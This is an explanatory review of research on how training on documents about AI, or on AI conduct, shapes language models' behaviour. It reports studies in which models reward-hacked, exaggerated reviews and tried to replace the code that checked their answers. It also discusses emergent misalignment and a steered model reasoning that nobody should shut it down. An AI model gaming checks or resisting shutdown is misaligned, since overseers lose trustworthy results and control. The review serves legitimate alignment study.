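A model could have done well on the first group of questions by remembering how an AI had acted in a similar document, since there were about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. The second group makes this explanation much less likely. The models evidently generalized from the documents about aligned AI, while those about misaligned AI had no effect beyond the situations they covered. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

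The prompt tells the model that it is an AI assistant, and the model chooses between two descriptions of actions. The models never designed a successor or deceived anyone, and Tice and colleagues say that models this small lack the abilities needed for more realistic tests. The documents therefore changed what the models said they would do. Blandfort and Pawar found that such answers predict a model's measured behaviour poorly, so the fall from 45 to 9 per cent doesn't show that the models' behaviour would improve nearly as much.

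However, the documents may change more than the model's answers, because a pretrained model produces the assistant's conduct by predicting what the assistant would do next. A woman can think that people in her profession are honest and still lie to a client, but if the documents changed the model's predictions about AI assistants in every kind of text, they would change the assistant's conduct too.

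But a model can predict one thing in a multiple-choice question and another midway through a long task, much as Mondal and colleagues' models treated a die differently in answers than in stories. To find out whether the documents had changed the models' behavior, researchers would have to give the models a task where they could actually deceive someone, without first describing the dilemma.

Post-training reduced the differences between the models but didn't remove them. All four had the same supervised training on conversations, then training on preferred and rejected responses. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unchanged text chose the misaligned action on 34 per cent of the first group of questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. The gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

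Before post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI scored worse than the model trained on unchanged text, but afterwards it scored better. Tice and colleagues suggest that training a model on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later. If so, a developer can't judge a document's lasting effect only from the pretrained model's answers.

### When descriptions change what a model does

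*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, measured how pretrained models behaved after further training on one of two sets of synthetic documents. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as o3 did in METR's tests. One set of documents claimed that Claude always does this when it gets the chance, and the other claimed that it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

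The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to hack. In one, the model had to write a persuasive review of a phone, and exaggerating the phone's features or playing down its problems counted as a hack. The largest model's rate of hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on the documents that said Claude always hacks, and fell from 4.7 to 3.5 per cent after training on the other documents. For Haiku, a smaller Claude model, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set of documents and fell from 4.1 to 2.9 per cent after the second. One of the other models did not hack more after training on the documents that said Claude always hacks.

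These changes are in the model's conduct, since it wrote the exaggerated review, but they are small compared with the behavior described in the documents. A model that matched those descriptions exactly would have hacked nearly every time. Some criteria were also vague enough for a harmless response to meet them, as when the model wrote pretentiously about a painting.

Hu and colleagues used a more clear-cut test in which a model could replace the code that checked its answers to programming problems. After further training that rewarded only the correct response format, Haiku tried to replace the code in 0.09 per cent of cases if it had been trained on documents saying that Claude always hacks, compared with 0.02 per cent without the documents. The version trained on these documents succeeded in 0.03 per cent of cases, while the other versions never succeeded.

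The documents had a larger effect on what the models wrote in a scratchpad before acting. In the largest model, the share of responses that reasoned about how to get more reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent after training on the documents that said Claude always hacks, and to 2.2 per cent after training on those that said Claude never does. Some documents in the second set argued that following the user's intentions is the best way to get a high reward. Hu and colleagues think this is why the model reasoned about reward more often, even though it hacked less.

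More realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects. The models almost never tried to replace the checking code, and any remaining increases in hacking were slight. In some versions, the documents still affected how often models told users what they wanted to hear about politics.

### Conduct that changes beliefs and self-descriptions

A model can also learn to act in a certain way without reading any claim about itself, and this can change how it describes itself. Wu and colleagues trained models on first-person reactions that hardly ever named a belief, and the models then chose the underlying belief more often on a questionnaire. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a finding by Jan Betley and others that a model trained on archaic names for birds took on the character of someone living in the 1800s. Nobody had told the model what century it was in, but it had apparently learned what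 kind of person uses such names and then acted like one.

A similar inference might explain why reward hacking can lead to other bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that models which learned to hack during reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly. Changing one line of the system prompt during training to say that hacking was acceptable or desirable reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the models still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time.

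The paper proposes that models learn from pretraining that hacking and misalignment go together, so a model that learns to hack also becomes more like a misaligned AI. The added line breaks this connection by giving the hacking a different meaning. Similarly, in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, people paid $20 had a good reason to lie about a dull task, and their opinion of it changed less than that of people paid $1. In both cases, an explanation for the behaviour seems to have limited its wider effects.

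If this is right, what a model infers from its own hacking depends on how its pretraining text portrayed AI systems that hack. Researchers could test this by giving the same hacking tasks to three groups of models, whose pretraining text presented hacking as a harmless game, as a sign of malice, or not at all. If all three groups became equally misaligned, that would be evidence against the proposed explanation.

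A model whose behaviour has changed might not be able to describe the change. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that models can sometimes describe behaviour they have learned. The researchers wanted models to report unintended side effects, for example that training on customer service conversations had made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

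One study compared 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published with their original versions, using 1,523 safety prompts. It then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour had changed. The adapter also worked to some extent on models and kinds of harm that it hadn't been trained on.

This suggests that a fine-tuned model contains some information about how its conduct has changed, but it doesn't show that the model would report the change without help. Researchers trained the adapter on labels from their own measurements, so it is rather like a truth probe that answers in sentences. Its reports could be useful for checking a model and still be poor evidence of what the model would have said about itself without the adapter.

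### Training that affects claims to be conscious

Developers often try to stop assistants from claiming to be conscious. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied how this might affect what models say about other things. They altered activations in three small models rather than retraining them. In one experiment, they removed the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In another, they steered the models along a direction that made them more likely to agree that they were conscious.

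Both changes affected the models' answers about many subjects. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ordinary models rated themselves 2.17 on average for having a mind, compared with 4.77 without the refusal direction and 7.04 with steering. The models also attributed more mind to animals, chatbots and natural objects, and expressed more belief in God. Removing the refusal direction didn't significantly change their scores on tests of reasoning about what other people think.

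Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training links claims to be conscious with harmless beliefs about animals and religion. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after the training that made it an assistant. The angle between the direction for safe responses and the direction for attributing minds to things widened from 100 to 110 degrees, so the two became more opposed. A similar comparison using physical properties, such as durability, showed no significant change.

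Steering may partly have made the models give high ratings whatever the question was about, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the result. The steered models gave technology an average of 6.82 for having a mind, compared with 7.11 for humans. The ordinary models gave technology 1.88, almost the same as the average of 1.86 in a survey of 500 people. Steering pushed nearly all the ratings towards 7 and left those for humans where they already were.

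A general tendency to give high ratings might also account for some of the results on religion and values. Kim and colleagues used 95 questions from a large American social survey, and steering brought the models' answers closer to those of the human respondents overall. In the three examples they describe in detail, the models became more likely to say that they believed in an afterlife, believed in God and felt in control of their lives, which are all more positive answers. Questions where moving closer to the human answers means disagreeing more would distinguish a change of belief from a tendency to agree.

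If steering did change what the models took themselves to be, some of the other changes might follow by ordinary inference. A model may already treat conscious beings as deserving protection. If it then accepts that it is conscious, it has a reason to say that nobody should shut it down, even though its values haven't changed. Training a model to claim consciousness could affect its stated preferences in the same way. Researchers could check by asking the original model how people should treat a conscious AI. If its answers matched what the trained model said about its own treatment, the training would mainly have changed the model's belief about whether it is conscious.

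The models also rated their own minds about the same as those of chatbots in general, before and after each change. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models answer questions about themselves from a theory of AI assistants. All of Kim and colleagues' evidence about beliefs and values comes from questionnaires. To learn whether a steered model relies on its belief in animal minds, a researcher could ask it to plan a farm and see how much space it gives the pigs.

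### A theory first, then conduct

Training on documents about AI changed multiple-choice scores by up to 36 percentage points in Tice and colleagues' experiments, but changed the rate of hacking in Hu and colleagues' largest model by less than five points. The experiments used different models and different kinds of bad behaviour, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, but they show why a large change in answers isn't a reason to expect an equally large change in conduct. Training on conduct can have wider effects. Training on bad medical advice changed Llama's behaviour and, for claims about atrocities, what a truth probe detected inside it, though the advice stated no theory about history or AI.

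Training a model on a theory may have effects that don't appear in its answers or its conduct until it is later trained on conduct. Hu and colleagues took models that had read the documents about hacking and trained them with supervised learning to follow requests. After this, all the models reasoned very little about reward. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in a simple environment that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. Every model hacked more, whatever it had read, but the models that had read that Claude always hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

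The supervised training had evidently not erased what these models had learned from the documents. A tester who examined them at that stage might have concluded that the documents had no lasting effect. All of the models learned to hack, but the later training also seems to have affected their reasoning differently. That difference could matter in a new situation, where a model that reasons about reward might find hacks it had never practised.

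Teaching a model a good theory first doesn't always protect it from bad conduct later. Tice and colleagues tested whether documents about aligned AI would prevent emergent misalignment, and the documents did not. By contrast, the single line that described hacking as acceptable during training was very effective. That line was in the prompt during training and applied directly to what the model was learning to do. The documents described how other systems had behaved in other situations, and the model had read them long before.

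Some developers may want to combine the two approaches by explaining the behaviour they want before training a model on examples of it. Sturgeon and colleagues mention model spec midtraining, a method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2026 to help alignment training generalise across the assistant persona. A fair test would train two models on the same examples, give only one the explanation first, and compare them in situations that neither the explanation nor the examples covered. If the models differed only in the reasons they gave, the explanation would have taught a theory to endorse. If they also acted differently when nobody asked for their reasons, the model that received the explanation would be relying on what it had learned from it.
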